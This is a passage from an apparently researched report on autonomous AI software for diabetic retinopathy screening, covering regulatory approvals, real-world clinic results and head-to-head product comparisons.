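For the handheld version, the FDA (2024) received two studies, with 317 and 362 participants. Operators who had never photographed an eye used the Optomed Aurora, a portable camera, and could submit pictures up to six times. About 99% of participants got a result, and nine in ten did not need dilating drops. This is much better than field workers usually manage with handheld cameras, and the repeated attempts must explain part of the difference. The software flagged everyone with moderately severe disease or worse (ETDRS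 level 43 or above). About 12% of participants had more-than-mild retinopathy, so positive predictive value was only 68% in one study and 53% in the other. In a clinic with similar patients, a third to a half of referrals would be unnecessary.

AEYE Health announced this as the first clearance of a fully autonomous system with a handheld camera, as Retinal Physician reported.

iPredict-DR is the newest of the four products. Fierce Biotech described it as software for detecting mild retinopathy, but its cut-off is more-than-mild, like the others. iHealthScreen enrolled 922 people, and 871 entered the main analysis. The system found 184 of 215 people with disease and cleared 602 of 656 without it, according to the FDA (2026). The operators took every picture without drops, using an iCare DRSPlus camera, after at most half an hour of self-training.

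Unusually, the trial counted people as diseased if the experts could not grade their photographs, and marked the software wrong if it had cleared them. IDx had left such people out of its main analysis. iHealthScreen's summary cites this rule to support its claim that its system is equivalent to IDx's. The summary also places ETDRS level 20, which is mild disease, on both sides of the cut-off, but the second mention is presumably a mistake for level 35.

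| Product and camera | FDA decision | People enrolled (analysed) | Share with disease | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, Topcon NW400 | April 2018 | 900 (819) | 24% | 87.2% (82–91) | 90.7% (88–93) |
| EyeArt, two Canon cameras | August 2020 | 942 (655) | 14% of eyes | 94.4% of eyes | 86.3% of eyes |
| AEYE-DS, Topcon NW400 | November 2022 | 531 (462) | 12% | 93.0% (83–97) | 91.4% (88–94) |
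| AEYE-DS, handheld, study 1 | April 2024 | 317 | 12% | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, study 2 | April 2024 | 362 | 12% | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) |
| iPredict-DR, iCare DRSPlus | July 2026 | 922 (871) | 25% | 85.6% (80–90) | 91.8% (89–94) |

*The EyeArt percentages pool the four groups in the summary, and were calculated from its counts.*

The products can't be ranked from this table because the patients differed from trial to trial and most of the sensitivity intervals overlap. The two lowest sensitivities were also measured in the most cases, about 200 each. AEYE-DS's 93% was measured in 57 people, and two more misses would have brought it below 90%.

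The trials also tested whether a second set of photographs of the same eye gives the same result. IDx-DR's results almost always agreed, as the previous section described, but they are not strictly comparable with the others because IDx counted patients instead of eyes. For iPredict-DR, three operators photographed 50 people, and their results agreed for 91% of eyes, against a pass mark of 80%. In similar tests, EyeArt scored 90% and the handheld AEYE-DS 95%. These figures suggest that for roughly one eye in ten, the result can depend on who takes the photographs, most likely when the disease is close to the cut-off.

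### Europe's CE mark

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. No central agency reviews the evidence. Except for the lowest-risk products, the company hires a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices. A certificate from any notified body is valid across the Union. Grzybowski, Liu and colleagues note in *Global approval and certification of ophthalmic AI devices* that this arrangement can lead to differences in how strictly companies are examined.

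The regulation has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for a diagnosis normally belongs in class IIa, for moderate risk. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. For class IIa, the notified body audits the company's quality system and checks the technical file for a sample of its products. The file must include a clinical evaluation, but the regulation does not prescribe a prospective trial or a reference standard.

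Retinal software is hard to place on this scale. Missed proliferative retinopathy can cause permanent blindness, which would point to class III, but the software only decides whether a person sees a specialist, and most missed cases are far from that stage. Companies and notified bodies have reached different answers. Grzybowski and colleagues list 19 products with a CE mark as of August 2025, though they do not claim the list is complete. Two estimate the risk of heart disease. The other 17 nearly all do much the same job, but the review puts five in class I, eight in IIa, two in IIb and two in III. Sources also differ on the class of a single product, EyeArt, which Grzybowski and colleagues place in IIa, while Ophthalmology Breaking News' *Eyenuk secures FDA clearance for additional camera in diabetic retinopathy detection* reports IIb.

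Class I matters most because companies certify these products themselves, and no notified body reviews the evidence. The five products listed in Class I probably date from the older European directive, which put most software in this lowest class. Under transitional rules, such products can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if the company has met certain deadlines for applying under the new regulation. iPredict is one of the five, so iHealthScreen could sell it in Europe as a low-risk product before the FDA had reviewed the 922-person trial.

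A doctor in Europe who wants to see the evidence behind a CE mark often can't. The regulation requires companies to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. For a class IIa product, the public record may be just a certificate and whatever the company has chosen to publish. Some of these products have good published studies. RetCAD and SELENA+, for example, come from groups that publish widely, and IDx-DR and EyeArt were tested in American trials. But a buyer can't tell from the CE mark alone which products have such studies.

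#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. Retinal software is therefore high-risk in class IIa or above, but not in class I. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the product's life, show that its training data are relevant and representative, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The last duty is hard to reconcile with an autonomous system, whose selling point is that nobody reads the image. Oversight would probably have to mean monitoring the system's results over time and being able to stop it.

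The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the Act as passed gave AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending that deadline to August 2028. Until the Act's duties apply to these products, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law governing retinal software. Grzybowski and colleagues expect companies to have to satisfy both laws after that.

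### China and Australia

Chinese regulators have mostly treated the software as an aid to doctors. Grzybowski and colleagues list eight approved products for reading fundus photographs, starting with several in 2020. Six are in class III, the highest-risk group, and seven are for use with a clinician. The eighth, a fundus camera with built-in diagnosis approved in 2025, is fully autonomous according to the review, but it is in class II. This suggests that Chinese risk classes depend on more than autonomy, since a product that works without a clinician would otherwise be expected to be in the higher class.

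Australia has been more open to autonomous use. In 2022, the Therapeutic Goods Administration approved iPredict, with fully automated reports, for diabetic retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration and glaucoma. The FDA cleared only the retinopathy part, four years later. RetinoScan, another retinopathy product, is in class IIa in Australia and class III in the European Union. Regulatory class is a poor guide to a product's quality, and a clinic comparing products would learn more from the trials.

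### Accuracy and benefit

All the trials in the table measured whether the software agreed with expert graders. None followed patients to see whether they went to a specialist, had treatment or kept their sight. Babić and colleagues note that most of the evidence in the field as a whole also comes from accuracy studies. A sceptic can argue that the FDA has approved a test without knowing whether it helps patients.

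The usual reply is that screening for diabetic retinopathy already has proven benefit, so software that finds the same disease accurately should bring the same benefit. Large trials showed decades ago that timely treatment prevents most severe sight loss, and retinopathy is no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age people in England and Wales. The IDx-DR trial supports this argument for sight-threatening disease. The software flagged 37 of the 38 people who had it according to photographs, and 47 of 51 when OCT scans were also counted. A trial that measured blindness would also have to be very large. Only 16 of the 819 people in the IDx-DR analysis had proliferative disease, and most of them would need treatment whichever group they were in.

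This reply is convincing about treatment, but it depends on flagged patients getting treated. The English results came from a programme with a national register, invitations, follow-up of people who miss appointments, and hospital clinics for treatment. An American family doctor who buys a camera and a software licence gets only the image grading.

The FDA's reasoning also depends on patients getting further eye care. In its summary for IDx-DR, the agency treats a false alarm as a minor risk because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. It treats a missed case as tolerable because retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch it, and because some of these patients will go to their yearly eye examination. Yet Malvina Eydelman, who headed the FDA division for eye devices, acknowledged in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect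 diabetic retinopathy* that about half of people with diabetes skip that examination. They are the least likely to have a second examination that corrects the software's mistakes, so they depend on returning for the next year's screening.

The special controls require a company to warn patients that they need follow-up care, but do not require it to find out how many patients get that care after the software goes on sale.

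## How well do the systems perform in working clinics?

In the American pivotal trials, operators had recent training and a protocol for retaking poor pictures, and some trials excluded people with known retinopathy. Clinics that use the software every day have less control over which patients come and how good the pictures are. Google's system in Thailand and India is the best-documented example of daily use, and several teams have pooled results from many smaller studies.

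### The pooled figures

Joseph, Selvaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based automated diabetic retinopathy screening in real-world settings*, combined 34 studies of software reading images from real clinics and screening programmes, and found a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. Ran, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world prospective validation and economic evaluation of deep learning-based diabetic retinopathy detection*, included 47 studies, all prospective, and reported an AUC of 0.974 for sight-threatening disease and 0.959 for referable disease. These averages are only a little below the best results on stored images.

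Joseph and colleagues' figures apply "among gradable images", which leaves out a large part of a clinic's work. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them with referable disease, software with the pooled accuracy would refer 193 people if every picture were readable, and 94 of them would have the disease. If a fifth of the people had unreadable pictures and the clinic referred them as well, referrals would rise to about 354, with 200 of them due to poor pictures alone. Only about a quarter of the people referred would have the disease, compared with about half before. A study that reported accuracy on gradable images would give the same 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity in both cases.

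The condition also affects comparisons within the pooled data. Software did slightly better on pictures taken without dilating drops than on the whole collection, but only "when acceptable quality imaging could be obtained". That restriction removes the people whose small pupils spoil the picture, who are the ones the drops are for. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely in any case. (The same analysis gives a pooled accuracy of 81%, lower than both sensitivity and specificity. No single study could produce that, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so the figure probably comes from a different mix of studies.)

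Individual results vary a good deal around the average. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese study of about 47,000 patients in which the software had 83% sensitivity and 93% specificity. In a Zambian study of 1,574 patients, the figures were 92% and 89%. Ran and colleagues found eight features that significantly changed accuracy for referable disease. Only one, the design of the model, was a property of the network itself. The others included the region, the clinical pathway, the use of drops, image quality control, the grading criteria and the reference standard.

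Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the underlying studies. Joseph and colleagues rated the studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias. Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023) rated every study in their similar review, *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, as having an unclear or high risk, according to AJMC (2023). Ahmed (2026) reviewed 30 studies in *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* but declined to pool them because their patients, cameras and thresholds differed too much. The pooled 94% fairly summarizes the published research but is a poor guide to how a system will perform in any particular clinic.

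### Google's system in Thailand

Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google began testing its software there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Google installed it in 11 clinics, where its researchers regularly observed and interviewed nurses over eight months.

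*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes clinics where many pictures fell short of the quality the software required. To protect accuracy, the developers had set the software to reject any picture below a certain standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses sometimes thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them.

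The internet connection caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, as Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported, and in some clinics the connection dropped. Uploading one picture per eye would take two to three minutes, before any retakes. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

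In response, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic referring all these patients automatically (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but specialists, whose shortage was the reason for using the software, had to review a fifth of the images. Nurses benefited when the images were good and the internet connection held. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

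Google and its Thai partners measured accuracy in the same programme. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed results from 7,651 people screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result on the spot, and a regional retina specialist read every image as a safety check. The reference standard was adjudicated grades from retina specialists.

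The software had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists who checked the images. The false-alarm rates were nearly the same, but the software would miss about nine of every 100 people with the disease and the specialists about 15. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, and the confidence intervals (87–95% and 79–90%) overlap. The strict reference standard explains part of the software's lead, as it did in the earlier Thai comparison on stored images.

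The sites referred 2,412 people (31.5%) for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor sight. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. At the same referral rate, that would mean about 850,000 referrals a year, or more than 4,000 for each of the 200 retina specialists. General ophthalmologists could take many of these patients, but the software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease does not show whether the country has enough appointments.

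### Checking the software in India

Google's system, now known as ARDA, has been used for much longer in southern India. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated ARDA in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, after it had screened about 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. They believe this was the first large published evaluation of any authorised eye AI after its release. It appeared almost seven years after the FDA allowed IDx-DR onto the market.

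About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 images at random from those ARDA had processed for all its users. Three American ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20, graded each image and discussed their disagreements. The team kept only the images on which all three reached a consensus. The published analysis covers 4,537 images, one per patient, from Aravind's vision centres, diabetes clinics and hospitals between January 2019 and July 2023.

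Random sampling prevents anyone from choosing favourable clinics or patients. The consensus rule probably makes the software look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out images that experts disagree about, which are also the ones the software is most likely to get wrong. Google employees also ran much of the study, although the graders came from outside the Indian clinics.

Among gradable images, ARDA had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative disease. It graded four of the 146 images in this group as moderate, which still led to a referral, so Brant and colleagues report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. With no misses in 146 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. They estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this severe, and 2% of that would be about 450. For all sight-threatening disease,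 which includes macular oedema, sensitivity was 95.9%. The software failed to refer 3.7% of this group, and the misses were cases of macular oedema.

In an earlier prospective study in India, Google's software detected 89% to 93% of cases, depending on the site and the version. That study also counted moderate disease, which is harder to spot, so the later figures are not evidence that the software improved.

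ARDA rejected 20.9% of the images as ungradable, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from everyone else, probably because older people more often have cataracts and pupils that do not open fully. Together, the ungradable images and those it graded as moderate or worse made up at least 36% of the sample. All of these met the criteria for referral, more than half of them only because the software could not read them. Staff could take up to three photographs per eye and then use drops, so the share of patients who left without a result may have been lower than the share of images rejected. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers made the quality check strict on purpose to give the grading algorithm better pictures, the same choice that had frustrated the nurses in Thailand.

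### One result, two grading scales

A system's measured accuracy on the same images can also change with the scale specialists use to grade them. Researchers in the Netherlands ran IDx-DR on images of people with type 2 diabetes in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System, and three retina specialists graded the same images on two scales. Ansari and colleagues report that sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 91% on the EURODIAB scale, which comes from a European diabetes study, and 68% on the international scale. Specificity was almost the same, at 84% and 86%.

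The difference arose because the two scales define referable retinopathy differently. Judging by the published figures, 6 to 9 in 100 people had it on the international scale and fewer than 5 in 100 on the EURODIAB scale. The extra cases on the international scale were probably mostly eyes with microaneurysms and a few haemorrhages, and the software failed to flag many of them.

The relevant figure is closer to 91% for a programme such as England's, which gives these eyes a routine recall, and closer to 68% for a clinic that follows the American cut-off. That 68% is well below the 87.2% from the pivotal American trial, which used a similar cut-off. Some of the gap may arise because the trial deliberately recruited people at higher risk, whose disease is often more obvious.

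Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was only about 62% to 64% in the Hoorn study. Specificity was above 95%, so the software must have been using a stricter cut-off for this category than for referable disease. Some of the people it missed were probably still referred, as happened with the under-graded cases in India, but a programme that uses the severity result to decide who is seen first would give them too low a priority.

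### Australia, Punjab, Israel and Spain

Joseph, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a pragmatic trial, one that keeps close to ordinary care, in five Australian general practices and endocrinology clinics (*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care and endocrinology settings*). Between August 2021 and June 2023, the clinics screened 863 people using a camera with built-in AI, without pupil-dilating drops. Measured against human grading, sensitivity for referable disease was 83.7% (confidence interval 78.2% to 88.3%) and specificity was 96.1%. Even the upper end of the sensitivity interval is below the pooled 94%. The software missed about one in six cases of referable disease, yet more than 80% of patients and staff said they were very satisfied with it. Satisfaction is a weak measure of safety because patients who wrongly get the all-clear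 have no way of knowing.

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues tested software in Indian government clinics, which have fewer resources than Aravind's hospitals, and reported the results in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. They first compared three companies' products on 250 people and chose the best. Its maker then retrained it, and an optometrist used it on 343 people at a community health centre in Punjab between February and June 2022. For referable disease, sensitivity was 78.9% and specificity 98.1%, measured per eye. The software detected macular oedema in only nine of the 34 eyes that had it (26.5%).

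Its quality check hardly worked. The human graders could not read 50 of the 686 eyes, but the software graded 46 of them, including all 21 that had cataracts. A cataract is itself a reason to see an eye specialist, so a strict quality check would have helped these patients by rejecting their pictures.

*Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AEYE-DS with a Topcon NW500 camera in an Israeli hospital's endocrinology clinic. The operator had no background in eye care and used no eye drops. Of 256 patients without previously reported retinopathy, 245 (95.7%) got a result. The software flagged 76 people, or 29.6%, compared with between 16% and 21% in AEYE Health's American trials, where about 12% of participants had the disease. Patients at an endocrinology clinic may well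 have more retinopathy, but more false alarms would also raise the figure. Only 34 of the 76 had a follow-up examination at the hospital's own retina clinic, and four of them needed injections or laser treatment. The researchers did not examine people with negative results. The study therefore cannot separate the two explanations or estimate sensitivity and specificity, but it is good evidence that a beginner can take usable pictures.

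The four sites differed widely in how many pictures the software accepted:

| Site | Software accepted | Human graders accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu, 45 sites | 79% of images | 87% | 95.9% (sight-threatening) | 94.9% |
| Australia, five clinics | 87% of images | 84% | 83.7% (referable) | 96.1% |
| Punjab, one health centre | 99% of eyes | 93% | 78.9% (referable) | 98.1% |
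| Israel, one clinic | 96% of people | No human grading of all images | Not measured | Not measured |

In the first three rows, sensitivity falls as the software accepts more pictures. Three sites with different products and target diseases cannot establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern, because software that accepts poor pictures sends fewer people for needless appointments and gives more people a false all-clear. A clinic comparing products should therefore ask for both the sensitivity and the share of pictures accepted.

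In one Spanish programme, general practitioners already graded their patients' photographs when developers added NaIA-RD, a tool that advises the doctor by proposing a grade and judging whether the picture is good enough. Researchers compared results before and after the change in more than 42,000 patients. According to Ansari and colleagues, the doctors' sensitivity rose significantly and their specificity stayed high. On its own, the software found 96.9% of referable cases, compared with 87.1% for the doctors.

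A before-and-after study cannot rule out other changes over the same period, such as doctors becoming more practised at grading. Still, a tool that finds more disease than the person it advises clearly has the potential to help. The effect is also consistent with a smaller test that Ansari and colleagues describe, in which ophthalmologists' sensitivity rose from 87.3% to 93.3% when they used a different program. In that test, adding confidence levels and attention maps, which highlight the areas that influenced the software, raised sensitivity but lowered specificity.

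The Spanish researchers also reported that the software working alone would cut the doctors' workload to less than a quarter without missing any sight-threatening case. But patients would lose the safeguard of having a doctor look at every image, and the before-and-after results are not evidence for this arrangement because they come from doctors and software working together.

### What goes wrong in clinics, and what retraining can fix

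When accuracy disappoints, developers can retrain the network on new images. This helps with some causes of error and has no effect on others.

Image capture is the most common problem, and most of the remedies are physical. At first, bright rooms and power problems made 26% of images ungradable in the Punjab programme. Duggal and colleagues set up dark rooms with sealed windows, where patients sat for at least two minutes to let their pupils widen naturally. They also improved the seating and reinforced the equipment, and the share of gradable images rose to 95.6%. The optometrist also improved. In February, the software and the human graders agreed on image quality no more often than expected by chance, but by June agreement had reached 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. The company did not retrain the software in that time, so the improvement must have come from the people and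 the room, or from chance differences between months.

Operators elsewhere have had similar trouble. A researcher in a primary care study at Temple University suggested that robotic cameras might eliminate some of the user error, MDedge reported. Retraining a network on dim or blurred pictures can help it handle more of them, and Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* advises developers to use training data that match the picture quality of real clinics. But no training can recover a microaneurysm that the camera did not record. Developers can also loosen the quality check without retraining, but this risks the false reassurance seen in Punjab.

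Retraining is better suited to problems caused by patient mix. A network trained on few images from older patients, people with cataracts or a certain camera can learn from more of them. The clinics that most need a retrained network often have the least data, and Chen and Chen point out that cataracts, small pupils and poor imaging conditions may be more common among people who already have limited access to care.

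The Punjab study shows how hard it can be to tell whether retraining has worked. Duggal and colleagues report that sensitivity for any retinopathy rose from 68.4% to 99.6% after retraining, while specificity fell from 96.0% to 64.7%. But the retrained software flagged only 124 eyes, and the graders found retinopathy in 189, so sensitivity could not have been above 66%. The counts fit if the two new figures were swapped by mistake, since 64.7% of 189 is 122 eyes, and two false alarms bring the total to 124. On that reading, the retrained software flagged a smaller share of healthy eyes but did not find more of the disease, although the two phases also involved different patients and operators. The software still missed about three in four cases of macular oedema, which the company had also trained it to recognise.

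The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the disease is, which retraining cannot change. In Tamil Nadu, 3.7% of the gradable images showed severe or proliferative disease, and about half of the software's alarms for it were correct. If the disease were half as common, only about a third would be. The disease is likely to become less common among the people screened as a programme matures, because screening finds the long-standing cases in its first years and treated patients then leave the programme. The remaining cases may also be harder to detect. Brant and colleagues cite a Thai study of people screened two years running, in which the sensitivity of Google's software for sight-threatening disease fell from 95.0% in the first round to 90.1% in the second.

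Retraining a model also can't fix staffing and workflow problems. A more accurate model would not have shortened the upload times in Thailand or given the nurses more time with each patient. Offline software would have helped more, and researchers in Tanzania chose SELENA+, the Singapore system, partly because it doesn't need an internet connection. Beede and her colleagues later began holding workshops in which nurses and specialists designed the new routine before the software arrived.

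The grading scale is the easiest cause to correct, because the software is often working as designed. If a country refers patients at a different stage of disease, developers can retrain the network on images labelled by that country's graders, or move the threshold. Who can move the threshold depends on the product. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR, which sorts patients into categories, with RetCAD, which gives a continuous score. A screening programme can set its own cut-off on a continuous score, but the manufacturer sets it in a product with fixed categories.

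Any such change needs a fresh check because, as Brant and colleagues warn, an update meant to improve a system may make it worse. They recommend that companies monitor their products after release and publish the results, though they acknowledge that this is costly. For ARDA, three specialists graded each image, and the quarterly samples still covered fewer than one in 100 people screened.

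## How do rival products compare on the same patients?

RetCAD found 97% of the eyes with referable retinopathy at a mobile clinic in Western Australia, but only 70% of the patients with more-than-mild retinopathy at a diabetes hospital in north-eastern Germany. Both studies used version 2.2.0 of the software and the same cut-off. *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), the Australian study, compared the software's results with ophthalmologists' grades of the same photographs. In Germany, Poschkamp and colleagues had ophthalmologists widen each patient's pupils and examine the retina directly, so they could find disease that did not show in photographs taken through small pupils. IDx-DR had 87.2% sensitivity in its American trial, so a clinic choosing between the two products would pick RetCAD based on the Australian figure and IDx-DR based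 on the German one.

Studies also differ in their patients, cameras and share of unreadable images, and nobody can correct for all these differences afterwards. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the most informative way to compare products is to run them all on the same images.

### A comparison without names

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large test of this kind. Of the 23 companies invited to run their software on photographs from Veterans Affairs hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta, five took part, with seven programs between them. The 311,604 images came from 23,724 patients and 34,901 screening visits between 2006 and 2018, and included some that human graders had found unreadable.

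The seven AI programs had sensitivities from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificities from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the hospitals' original grades. These hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, and mild disease made up 72% of the cases. Most screening programmes do not refer people with mild disease, so the unusually strict target explains part of the shortfall, but it does not explain missed proliferative retinopathy. When specialists regraded a sample of 735 visits, one AI program had found only 74.4% of the proliferative cases, while the hospitals' graders had found them all. Only one of the seven AI programs matched those graders on both sensitivity and specificity.

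The same programs' alarms were also correct more often in Seattle (42% to 63%) than in Atlanta (25% to 39%). Retinopathy was only slightly more common in Seattle, at 13.7% of visits against 12.3% in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues suggest that a higher rate of disease in Seattle explains the gap, but their figure for disease there includes unreadable sets of photographs. The larger difference was that staff routinely widened patients' pupils in Atlanta but not in Seattle. As a result, 16.2% of Seattle's sets were unreadable, against 2.5% of Atlanta's, and the study counted an unreadable set as a correct reason for referral.

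The companies had asked for anonymity, so the paper labels the programs A to G. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare this to a cancer trial that reports a survival benefit without naming the drug. A hospital could learn from the paper that a product already in clinical use missed a quarter of the most dangerous cases, but it could not tell whether that was the product it had bought.

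### Eight named products in London

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reported each product's results under its own name. The researchers invited 25 companies, and eight took part. They ran the eight products on a secure server, using photographs from 202,886 consecutive visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. The 126,365 people screened were mostly South Asian, White or Black, and many lived in deprived areas. No company had trained its software on these images or could see the human grades. The NHS and two charities paid for the study.

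The researchers tested the software for triage, as a replacement for the first human grader, so they counted a result as positive if the product found any sign of retinopathy or could not read the images. The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye. Human graders could read the photographs from 195,816 visits, and 24,479 of these (12.5%) showed referable disease.

| Product | Referable disease flagged | Mild retinopathy with maculopathy flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | Flagged without referable disease | Visits sent to human graders |
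|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 147,957 |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 97,671 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 94.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 130,812 |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 68,779 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 100,391 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 83.5% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 56,956 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 79.9% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 45,860 |
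| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 65,862 |

*The last column covers all 201,438 visits with complete grading, including those whose photographs human graders could not read.*

The products differ much less on proliferative disease than on mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which made up 76% of the referable cases. EyeCheckup AI, DRISTi and Retmarker are hard to recommend at these settings. EyeArt found more disease than EyeCheckup AI and DRISTi with fewer false alarms, and MONA and Remidio each found more than Retmarker with fewer false alarms. Among the other five products, a programme that wants to find more disease has to accept more false alarms. Using NEC instead of EyeArt would find roughly 120 more referable cases, but human graders would have to read about 50,000 more sets of photographs.

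The choice between EyeArt and MONA is less clear. The counts below, apart from the last row, were calculated from the published percentages.

| | EyeArt | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Referable cases missed, of 24,479 | about 440 | about 3,870 |
| Missed cases that were mild retinopathy with maculopathy | about 410 | about 3,740 |
| Missed cases that were proliferative | about 12 | about 63 |
| False alarms, of 171,337 visits without referable disease | about 68,200 | about 23,100 |
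| False alarms in people with no retinopathy at all | about 34,800 | about 5,700 |
| Visits sent to human graders, including unreadable sets | 97,671 | 45,860 |

With EyeArt, graders would read about 15 more image sets for each extra referable case found. The actual increase in work would be smaller, because about half of EyeArt's false alarms were in people who had background retinopathy, and a second grader already reads those sets in the English programme.

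How much MONA's missed cases matter depends on what would have happened to the patients. Rudnicka and colleagues looked at the 18,887 referable cases in people whose sight was better than 6/12. Depending on the product, the software cleared five to 24 people whom the programme had urgently referred for retinopathy, and six to 56 whom it had referred less urgently. Most of the others had gone to a local clinic for new photographs after one, three or six months. If the software had cleared them, they would have waited a year or two, long enough for some to lose sight that treatment could have saved. The study did not follow them, so it cannot show how many.

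Some of the gap between the products and the human graders arises because only the graders could see letter-chart results, which decide whether some eyes count as having maculopathy. The researchers therefore tried a rule that also sent anyone with sight of 6/12 or worse to a human grader. In Rudnicka and colleagues' *Supplementary appendix* (2025), this raises MONA's sensitivity from 84.2% to 88.1% and takes all eight products above the 85% that the programme asks of its graders. It also raises the share of visits that MONA sends to graders from 22.8% to 35.1%, while EyeArt's share rises less, from 48.5% to 53.9%.

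The products also handled unreadable photographs very differently. Human graders could not read the photographs from 5,622 visits. The published percentages imply that EyeArt sent about 96% of these visits for human review and MONA only about 36%, so MONA cleared some 3,600 of them. Some of the photographs may have been clear enough for the software. But in England, patients with unreadable photographs go on to a slit-lamp examination, which they would miss if the software wrongly cleared them.

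Six of the eight products have a second approved threshold, designed to detect more severe disease. At that threshold they raised fewer false alarms and found less referable disease, though some still caught nearly all the pre-proliferative and proliferative cases. The table ranks each product at only one threshold, so some could rank differently if a programme used the other.

### Why the comparison favours the human grader

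Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as the first human graders on pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. They compare the products with the share of cases that first graders called referable, which was 95.8% for proliferative disease. But a first grader who sees only background retinopathy still passes the images to a second grader, who can correct the mistake. Software that flags any disease is therefore more fairly compared with the share of proliferative cases in which first graders recorded some retinopathy, which was 98.4%. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded that share.

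However, the reference standard makes human graders look better than they are. Second graders re-read only a tenth of the sets that the first grader passes as normal, so the first grader's opinion becomes the final grade for the rest. If that grader missed disease, a product's correct detection counts as a false alarm.

Nobody knows how often this happened in London. Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier work in which human graders missed 2% to 4% of referable cases. At that rate, graders would have missed roughly 500 to 1,000 cases in a collection of this size, while EyeArt missed about 440 in total. The study therefore can't show whether EyeArt or a first grader misses more. Its conclusion about MONA and Retmarker is more reliable, because they missed nearly 4,000 cases each.

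The researchers checked whether their graders were typical. Between 2014 and 2022, first graders recognised 96.3% of active proliferative cases as referable in North East London and 96.7% in South East London. This suggests the results would carry over to similar centres, though the South East London figure depends on the same kind of reference standard.

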